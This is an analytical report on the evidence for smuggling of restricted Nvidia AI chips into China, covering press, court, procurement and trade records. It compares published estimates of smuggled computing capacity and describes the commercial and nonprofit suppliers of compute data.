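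Reporters can learn prices and delivery times through interviews. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*, a summary of the *Journal* article, reports that buyers could usually get chips within weeks and that a server with eight high-end chips cost around $300,000. It is much harder to find out how many chips a seller has. The *Journal* wrote only that the distributors were advertising what they "purport to be" restricted chips.

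Some sources described particular deals. A Chinese student told the *Journal* that he had carried six chips through Singapore's airport for $100 each. A business owner in Shenzhen told the *Times* about a shipment of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Swanson and Fu report in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* that he showed photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the delivery for $103 million.

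That is about $50,000 per chip. In the same month, *The Information* reported an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, which is also $50,000 each. The matching price makes both stories more believable, though a seller who was exaggerating would also know the going price. Photos and a message are stronger evidence than a claim alone, but they leave some doubt about whether all the chips arrived. Swanson and Fu drew on interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts and still called the scale of the trade unclear.

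Online listings are weaker evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. The implied total was around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several brokers can advertise the same shipment, and a seller can list chips he only hopes to get. 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* notes that some sellers were promoting Nvidia's B300 before they could supply it.

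### Contracts and court files

The *Financial Times* had better documents for its July 2025 investigation. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, the newspaper relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. According to Reuters' *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*, distributors in three provinces were selling the B200, then one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, to suppliers of data centers that served Chinese AI groups. One seller accounted for almost $400 million.

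A contract lists the product, the price and the parties, and company filings can help a reporter confirm that those parties exist. This is much stronger evidence than a stranger's account of his own business, but it shows only what people agreed to. The $1 billion figure was also partly an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the newspaper's wording, "estimated to be more than" $1 billion. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

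Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that 55% were B200s. Some of these may be the chips that American prosecutors later described in an indictment of Supermicro employees, so adding the two cases together could count them twice.

Prosecutors can get private messages and shipping documents that reporters rarely see. The Wire China, a business news outlet, used court documents to follow 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips each. Hao Global bought them from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million and said they were for a user in the United States, but the actual buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Reporters working from the Chinese end can seldom reconstruct both the original sale and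 the journey.

Court files also include orders that were never filled. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages between three people whom prosecutors accuse of trying to buy servers for China through Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with restricted chips. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. A reporter who saw only the first purchase order might have described it as one of the largest smuggling deals then known.

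### Procurement notices

Chinese universities, state institutes and military units publish notices of what they want to buy and who won the contract. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents for the *New York Times* investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, including some on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

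C4ADS later examined contracts dated July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). For example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

These notices are valuable because the buyer writes them for administrative reasons and has nothing to gain by exaggerating. They often list the product, price and seller, but usually not how the seller got the chips. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for its management school, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters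 report. It paid 874,700 yuan for the two, or more than $60,000 per chip. The record names the supplier, but Reuters couldn't find any contact details for it, and the chips' origin is unknown.

Researchers also have to distinguish a request from a purchase. C4ADS, for example, lists a Shanghai university's tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that no supplier had yet won. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. About 500 of the records describe military units trying to buy Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. These records are strong evidence of demand, but the number of successful purchases may be much lower.

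The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* takes a less direct approach, counting contracts that Nvidia's partners in China won from blacklisted buyers, subsidiaries of sanctioned defense contractors, or buyers whose names the authorities had concealed. This can identify companies worth investigating, but the contracts may have been for something other than Nvidia chips.

### Trade records

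Some countries' trade data list each shipment's sender, recipient and value, with a short description of the goods. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also studied the ownership of Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

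AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. Two of them carried a total of 24 A100s from a Vietnamese company to a firm in Hong Kong. The researchers connected both to an electronics manufacturer in Suzhou, relying partly on a shared website and a press article.

The other trail shows how incomplete such records can be. A Malaysian logistics firm sent China a consignment labeled as a "GeForce" H100, a product that doesn't exist, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. AEOW/INPACT suspects deliberate concealment, but a clerk may have made a mistake, and outsiders can't tell from the label what was in the box. The researchers couldn't identify the Malaysian supplier or find the Chinese buyer.

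It can also be hard to show that goods entering a country are the ones that later leave it. In 2024 C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. Diversion is the obvious suspicion, but the records didn't show that the hardware was the same. Matching serial numbers would be much better evidence.

### Why the public records give such small totals

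| Evidence | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* contracts, filings and interviews | About three months of 2025 | More than $1 billion |
| One seller's photos and message, shown to the *New York Times* | April 2024 | $103 million |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments in trade data | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million |
| C4ADS's 56 chips in procurement contracts | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | $1.7 million |

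The *Financial Times* total is about 600 times C4ADS's procurement total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, partly because it searched only about six months of government records. But the short period can't explain the gap, because the newspaper's total covers an even shorter one. At the rate the newspaper reported, sellers would have sold about $2.2 billion of chips during C4ADS's six and a half months, although the trade may have slowed by then.

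The type of buyer explains much more. Universities buy a few chips for a laboratory or a hospital and have to publish the contract. The distributors in the *Financial Times* investigation supplied data centers, and a private company can buy thousands of chips without publishing anything. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so a single order would be several times larger than everything C4ADS found in the contracts.

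C4ADS also counted only chips named in the documents. For example, a Peking University medical contract covered an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage equipment and a Huawei server, but any restricted chips in the server wouldn't be in the total. Trade data has the same limit, because a search can miss a shipment with a vague description. The 50 shipments were worth an average of $268,000, a little less than the *Journal*'s price for one eight-chip server, so this search mostly found small consignments.

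Multiplying the 56 chips by some factor can't correct for these gaps, because nobody knows what share of the trade appears in procurement contracts. The press totals, by contrast, may be too high, because they include deals that reporters know about only from the participants. Some of those deals may have been smaller than described or may have failed.

### Innocent explanations

A restricted chip found in China may have been exported legally before the controls covered it. In April 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that, after the United States expanded its controls, ten Chinese entities had acquired advanced Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* notes that Reuters couldn't tell whether the sellers had bought the servers before the rules changed. Nvidia said the tenders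 specified products exported before the restrictions.

The model of the chip helps to settle this question, because the rules for each one changed at different times.

| Chip found in China | Lawful exports to China | Possible innocent origin |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | Old stock or a used server |
| A800 | Until late 2023 | Old stock or a used server |
| H200 | Since January 2026, with a license | A licensed sale |
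| B200 | None | None, if the chip is really there |

This is one reason the B200s in the *Financial Times* report are stronger evidence of smuggling than an A100 in a university contract. Some of the 56 chips that C4ADS found could have entered China lawfully years earlier, so even that small number isn't a strict minimum for the number smuggled.

H200s in China have become harder to interpret as evidence of smuggling. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think tank's policy memo, explains that on January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department began to review exports of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The change did not lift the separate restrictions on organizations on the Entity List, which include Northwestern Polytechnical, but the university's supplier might have obtained chips that somebody else had imported under a license. The university's computing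 contracts are more suspicious. It awarded two of them that January, for access to servers with eight H200s each. If those servers were in China, the chips had probably arrived before anyone could lawfully import them under the new policy, but the records give little information about the servers' location.

Location matters because a Chinese company is generally allowed to use restricted chips in another country, subject to sanctions and limits on end use. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing with suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* describes a similar case in Australia, where more than 300 servers powered AI models for a company based in Beijing. These arrangements may weaken the controls,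 but they don't put any chips in China, so the chips shouldn't be counted as smuggled.

The law on offshore supply is also changing. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will require licenses, with an exception for some American companies. Investigators will therefore need to know when a server was shipped as well as where it is.

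Evidence linking Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies doesn't always show that the chips were smuggled. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Even if the identification is right, the developers could have rented the chips abroad. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. This is a good reason to ask where their chips are, but ownership alone doesn't show that any were diverted.

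Counterfeits and listings for chips the seller doesn't have are harder to rule out. A photograph of a server doesn't show what is inside it, and a reporter who contacts a seller without buying anything can't test the product. This probably matters little for large orders by data-center suppliers, who would soon notice fake chips, but it is a more serious problem for a total based on online advertisements.

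### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia has responded to many of these reports, and its emphasis has changed over time. In August 2024 a spokesman told the *New York Times* that the company complied with US export controls and expected its customers to as well, but could not track products after selling them. Swanson and Fu found no evidence that the banned chips in the markets had come directly from Nvidia.

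Nvidia was more dismissive in 2025. When Anthropic wrote about smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters, Fortune reported that the company called these stories "tall tales" and said the electronics were large, heavy and sensitive. That description fits a full server, but the student in the *Journal* article carried single chips about the size of a handheld game console.

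At a trade show in May 2025, Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Singapore's police had arrested three men that February over the sale of $390 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips, according to Beven's article in *The Economist*, *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Prosecutors had not established where those servers ended up, so Huang could reasonably have said that diversion to China was unproven in that case. But his claim that there was no evidence at all was hard to defend even then, given the arrests and Nvidia's inability to track its products after a sale.

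Sales in Singapore made up nearly 18% of Nvidia's total, which raised suspicions of smuggling. Nvidia explained that many customers receive their invoices in Singapore but have the chips shipped elsewhere, and that fewer than 2% of the chips sold there are delivered locally. A large sales figure for a country with few AI data centers is therefore weak evidence of smuggling by itself.

After the *Financial Times* investigation, Nvidia told Reuters that building data centers with smuggled products made little technical or financial sense, because the company offers service and support only for authorized products. The lack of support may well make the chips worth less to a buyer, but it doesn't mean the sales didn't take place. Customers who paid such high prices evidently expected to get the chips working.

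In December 2025 Nvidia described as "far-fetched" a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*). The report described temporary data centers abroad where people took servers apart before moving the chips to China. It was unverified, so some skepticism was reasonable. By May 2026 Nvidia was telling Gerut that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

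Nvidia did not respond to Reuters about Northwestern Polytechnical in November 2026. Later that month, 15 national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer a request for comment on the letter either, though its board announced a new committee the same day.

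## Estimating the smuggling that nobody reported

Reporters and prosecutors have described diversion cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025, but nobody knows how much they missed. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China through 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of China's capacity.

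Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways. One calculation starts from known cases of chips being diverted outside China, and the other from sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a seller there, so both calculations estimate the same flow of chips and should roughly agree.

### From alleged cases to a total

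The diversion side of the estimate starts with 12 allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from court files and news reports. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | about 80,000 | 141,000 H100e |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 50,000 | 111,000 H100e |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 H100e |
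| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 H100e |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the capacity, and in both it's unclear how many chips reached China. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly identify only $510 million worth as having gone to China. Other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total went there, so Epoch AI assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. It then reduces the estimates for all cases by about 20%, because some reports are probably false or exaggerated.

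What remains is still only the smuggling that somebody noticed. To get a total, Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

Total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The calculation is easy to follow with the middle of each range and a detection rate of 25%:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000 H100e

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000 H100e

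All cases: 106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000 = 192,000 H100e

After the general discount: 192,000 × 0.8 ≈ 154,000 H100e

Total: 154,000 ÷ 0.25 = 616,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median for this side, about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simulation samples each input from its full range and also seems to discount the smaller cases individually, which probably explains most of the difference.

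### The detection rate

The total is extremely sensitive to the detection rate. The table repeats the last step of the calculation with different rates.

| Detection rate | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,540,000 H100e |
| 25% | 616,000 H100e |
| 60% | 257,000 H100e |
| 80% | 193,000 H100e |

The gap between the results for 10% and 80% is almost as wide as the simulation's 90% interval. So uncertainty about this one number matters more than all the uncertainty about particular cases.

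Epoch AI gives two ranges for the share of smuggling that gets reported. The main text has a 90% interval of 10–80% and a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10–60% and a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the actual model, because 24.5% is the midpoint of 10% and 60% on a log scale, whereas the midpoint of 10% and 80% would be about 28%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate.

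At a rate of 80%, the total is smaller than the 282,000 H100e in the original allegations, because the discounts for false and failed cases are larger than the addition for unseen ones. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. That is slightly stronger than its result, which gives a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

Epoch AI's median of about 25% draws on evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments that they were too late to stop. They may also know of cases that are not yet public. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

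The analogy with tax evasion is reasonable but weak, because tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn what they usually miss, and nobody has done that for exported AI chips. CNAS argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the export controls, is underfunded, which would suggest a lower detection rate than for tax evasion. But reporters are also looking for smuggling, and a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers without a data center to put them in is fairly easy to notice.

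A single rate also ignores the size of the schemes. If 60% of the volume in very large schemes comes to light, but only 10% of the volume in smaller ones, the two big cases would imply about 216,000 H100e and the ten small ones about 240,000, for a total of 456,000 instead of 616,000. These rates are invented, and the opposite pattern is possible if the largest smugglers are also the most careful. But because two cases dominate the data, the estimate depends heavily on whether they are typical.

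The inputs to the calculation above are unstable. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Removing Megaspeed would lower the total from 616,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

The other development points the opposite way. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information*, based on accounts from two people, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all 12 cases in Epoch AI's list combined, though it's unclear how much the figure overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

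If the report is true, the model's estimate already included at least some of the new chips as undetected smuggling. Finding them raises both the detected amount and the detection rate, so adding them to the list and dividing by 25% again would overstate the total. The estimate should rise by much less than four times the size of the new case, and it might hardly rise at all.

### Counting the sellers

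The resale side doesn't need a detection rate, but it needs three other uncertain numbers:

Chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI followed CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 vendors, a 90% interval, based on the numbers of sellers that reporters had found. Each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which is a 95% interval. The second range is so wide that its ordinary midpoint, about 6,100, would be far too close to the top. A better central value is the midpoint on a log scale, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

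Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5

Chips per vendor: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565

Sold through vendors: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through these vendors. The rest go directly to companies that organize their own smuggling:

All smuggled chips: 118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a higher figure, with a published median of 169,000 chips for 2024. That median also takes the diversion side into account, but the resale side alone should come out above 144,000 because a few large vendors can sell more than all the others together. If three vendors sell 200, 1,600 and 12,000 chips, the middle one sells 1,600, but the average is 4,600, and the market total depends on the average. For vendor sales that follow a bell curve on a log scale with Epoch AI's range, the average is about 2,700 chips, or 1.7 times the central value. If every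 vendor's sales were independent of the others', 75.5 vendors would sell around 203,000 chips, which becomes 247,000 after dividing by 0.82.

But vendors' sales are surely not independent. When Nvidia's newest chips are scarce or customs officers become stricter, most vendors will sell less at the same time. At the other extreme, if every vendor sold the same unknown number of chips, the median would stay at 144,000. In Epoch AI's model, each vendor's sales depend partly on conditions across the market and partly on its own circumstances, so the resale median for 2024 should be between 144,000 and 247,000 chips.

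The evidence for 2025 is thinner because fewer reporters counted vendors that year, so Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also allowed for larger sellers in the months when the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, because one seller in the *Financial Times* investigation had almost $400 million in sales.

The 82% share is hard to check. Epoch AI supports it partly by noting that all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. But a company that smuggles chips only for itself doesn't have to advertise or deal with strangers, so its scheme is less likely to become known. The known cases would look much the same even if such schemes were common. Epoch AI's interval for the share, 57–96%, partly allows for this. At 57%, the 118,000 chips sold through vendors would imply 207,000 in total.

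The estimate could also count some chips more than once, because brokers can sell to other brokers, and the same server then appears in two vendors' sales. If such resales are common, multiplying the number of vendors by their average sales gives too high a total. The published formula does not correct for this.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the resale and diversion estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because its evidence includes specific quantities from indictments. The combined median, 660,000, is nevertheless closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high draw can raise the average much more than a very low draw can reduce it.

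Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one side usually meets an ordinary draw from the other. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000 H100e, although the separate intervals for the two sides start at 180,000 and 230,000. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two sides' errors have different causes. Five small cases are on both lists, and the *Financial Times* and Supermicro totals may include some of the same chips, so the lower end of the combined interval is probably a bit too high.

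### Three estimates with shared evidence

The two main estimates comparable to Epoch AI's come from CNAS and ChinaTalk. CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 by simulating two kinds of scheme. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers outside China and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or Nvidia, and send some of them on to China. The simulation's median was around 140,000 chips, which Epoch AI's comparison lists as 136,000. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025.

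| Estimate | Chips (median) | Capacity (median and 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 H100e (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
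| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in capacity than in chip counts. Epoch AI's chip count through 2025 is about 23% higher, but its capacity estimate is 46% higher because it also assumes newer chips. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the *Financial Times* had found widely on sale and which also appear in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. For 2024, it assumes fewer A100s, an older chip with about a third of an H100's capacity.

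To get its total, ChinaTalk added its own 312,000 H100e to CNAS's 140,000 chips, which it counted as one H100e each although CNAS's mix included many A100s. Using the table's 103,000 H100e for the CNAS chips would lower the sum from 452,000 to 415,000. ChinaTalk got its 90% interval by adding the two yearly intervals' lower ends together and their upper ends together. This makes the interval too wide for the inputs unless the two years' errors always go in the same direction.

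All three medians are of the same order, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share sources. Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor and its 2024 range for the number of vendors from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's total for 2024. For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI relied on the *Financial Times* investigation and the Supermicro case. If the sellers who talked to reporters exaggerated, all three estimates could be too high. Analysts behind the other two estimates also gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. This probably helped catch mistakes, but it makes the estimates even less independent.

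A single piece of news can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, after the Supermicro allegations. ChinaTalk acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat the results as definitive.

ChinaTalk had one independent comparison, but it was for China's computing power as a whole. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, and got 2.8 million H100e. A colleague separately estimated how much computing Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. The match is very weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total. If the true amount were twice ChinaTalk's estimate, the total would rise to about 3.25 million, still well within ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

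Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters, and in October 2026 it called the trade "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If Nvidia's share of the world total was about 60%, it had sold roughly 12 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be around 5% of its sales. The same chips would be about a third of China's computing capacity, which is the comparison that matters for export controls.

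### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs statistics are a more independent check because they don't depend on sellers' accounts or on which smugglers got caught. When one country exports goods to another, both normally record the shipment, so their totals should be similar. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared the two countries' records of servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of about $3.2 billion.

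Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs, since Malaysia cooperates with the United States and introduced a permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in 2025. The smuggler has much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because China doesn't enforce the American controls. The smuggler could therefore declare a server as "computer parts" when it leaves Malaysia and as a server when it enters China.

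Malaysian officers have found shipments with such false labels. In June 2026 they announced that they had seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The paperwork described the servers as ordinary computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another case that October, in which servers labeled "electric components" were on their way from one Asian country to another. The two shipments together were worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, and both came after the period it covers. They show that the method exists, but not how common it was in 2024 and 2025.

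Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, however:

- **Goods in transit.** The servers in the June seizure were in the airport's free trade zone, waiting to leave again. Countries often leave goods that only pass through such zones out of their export figures, even when the trade is perfectly legal.
- **Indirect routes.** An importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it thinks they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may list them as Malaysian while Malaysia lists them as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong.
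- **Different categories.** Customs officers in one country may honestly classify a partly assembled server as a part, and those in the other as a computer.
- **Prices and dates.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment can leave in one year and arrive in the next. These differences are normally small and can't explain why one figure is more than six times the other.

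The first three could be large. It would help to know whether a similar gap existed before the chip controls. An old, steady gap would suggest a difference in bookkeeping, while one that opened when smuggling became more profitable would be much more suspicious.

Even a server that did go from Malaysia to China may not have contained restricted chips, because ordinary servers are also traded in large numbers. The same problem affects figures for shipments into Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the amount a year earlier. Some of those systems could have been smuggled onward, but Malaysia was also building many data centers of its own.

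Serial numbers provide better evidence for individual servers. On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had traced servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to its late-2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer (The Star, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). This supports the Malaysian route in at least one case during the trade gap, but it can't show how much of the $3.2 billion took that route.

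If the entire $3.2 billion trade gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would still account for only part of Epoch AI's estimate. That sum would buy about 141,000 H100e at the ratio of price to capacity that Epoch AI used for the *Financial Times* report, or about 180,000 at the ratio in the Supermicro case. These figures are roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000 median, so most of the chips would have had to take other routes, such as the one through Thailand in the Supermicro case. The trade gap makes a total of only a few thousand smuggled chips less plausible, but it fits the low end of Epoch AI's interval about as well as the high end.

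## Commercial and nonprofit suppliers of compute data

Free estimates of AI computing power often contain figures that research firms produced for paying clients. SemiAnalysis, the best known of these firms, sells much more detail than Epoch AI publishes, but outsiders can check little of it. Epoch AI publishes its data for free and shows its calculations, but nearly all the donations it lists come from one grantmaker, and it takes some important inputs from SemiAnalysis.

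| Supplier | Who pays | Who sees the data | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's industry models | Cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, investors | Institutional clients | The parts that SemiAnalysis chooses to publish |
| Epoch AI's databases | Mostly Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker | Anyone | Data, formulas, much of the code, a log of corrections |
| Satellite companies' images | Trackers, financial firms, data center operators | The buyer, and the public if the buyer publishes them | Whether an analyst read a published image correctly |

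### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* estimates the IT power of more than 6,000 facilities for the years 2017 to 2032. Epoch AI's database has 99 sites, but SemiAnalysis also counts ordinary data centers. The firm uses permits, property records, satellite images and documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Software that recognizes objects in images speeds up the work.

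The model's most striking extra is a building-by-building split of OpenAI's and Anthropic's power between training and inference. None of the sources that SemiAnalysis lists would show this split directly, so SemiAnalysis presumably inferred it or got it from people in the industry.

A second product, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, covers chips and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. It gives quarterly shipments and prices for each chip, and each customer's installed capacity. Epoch AI has to work out most of these numbers from company accounts.

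These are two of SemiAnalysis's fourteen models. Clients get an Excel workbook and a dashboard, and buyers of the data center model also get a year of updates and calls with the analysts. SemiAnalysis sells the models only to institutional customers and publishes no price list, because its sales team sets a price for each client's intended use. The newsletter is a separate product at $500 a year, according to LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor*, and most of its more than 250,000 subscribers read only the free parts. An employee quoted by InfoQ said the firm had over 85 staff and that its core business was selling research products.

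SemiAnalysis also publishes some work free, including a video about the ten largest AI data centers and InferenceX, a benchmark that compares how well different chips run AI models. In its articles, it often publishes a conclusion but reserves the evidence for clients. In August 2026, for example, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) argued that SpaceX was on track to build about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. They had evaluated every suitable site but shared the list only with subscribers to the data center model, so other readers can't check whether those sites could support 10 gigawatts.

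### Other paid data and the image suppliers

Trackers also use chip shipment estimates from Omdia and leads from the data company Aterio, which Epoch AI credits with reporting the Goodnight site in Texas. Data Center Richness lists several more market research firms, including datacenterHawk and dcByte.

Omdia's estimate for Amazon shows how hard these figures can be to use. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 (Inferentia is an older Amazon design) but did not split the total by generation. Epoch AI inferred that roughly 1 million were older chips, while a SemiAnalysis chart suggested only about 200,000. Without either firm's calculations, Epoch AI could not explain the difference, so it published the whole range. The uncertainty had little effect because even a million of the older chips would provide only about a fifth of the computing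 power of all Amazon-designed chips.

The images come from a few companies that sell to almost anyone. Epoch AI mostly uses the reseller SkyWatch to buy existing images or order new ones from the satellite operators Vantor and Airbus. SkyWatch also offers images from Planet and others. Epoch AI gets some aerial photographs through another reseller, SkyFi. Space Daily reports that SkyFi also sells Vantor's images to individual users. Vantor (2026) advertises its images to financial firms and data center operators as a way to track construction and assess upcoming capacity.

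Images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Abilene campus covers about 3.5 square kilometers, so one image of it would cost about $50 at the lowest rate and over $1,000 at $300 per square kilometer.

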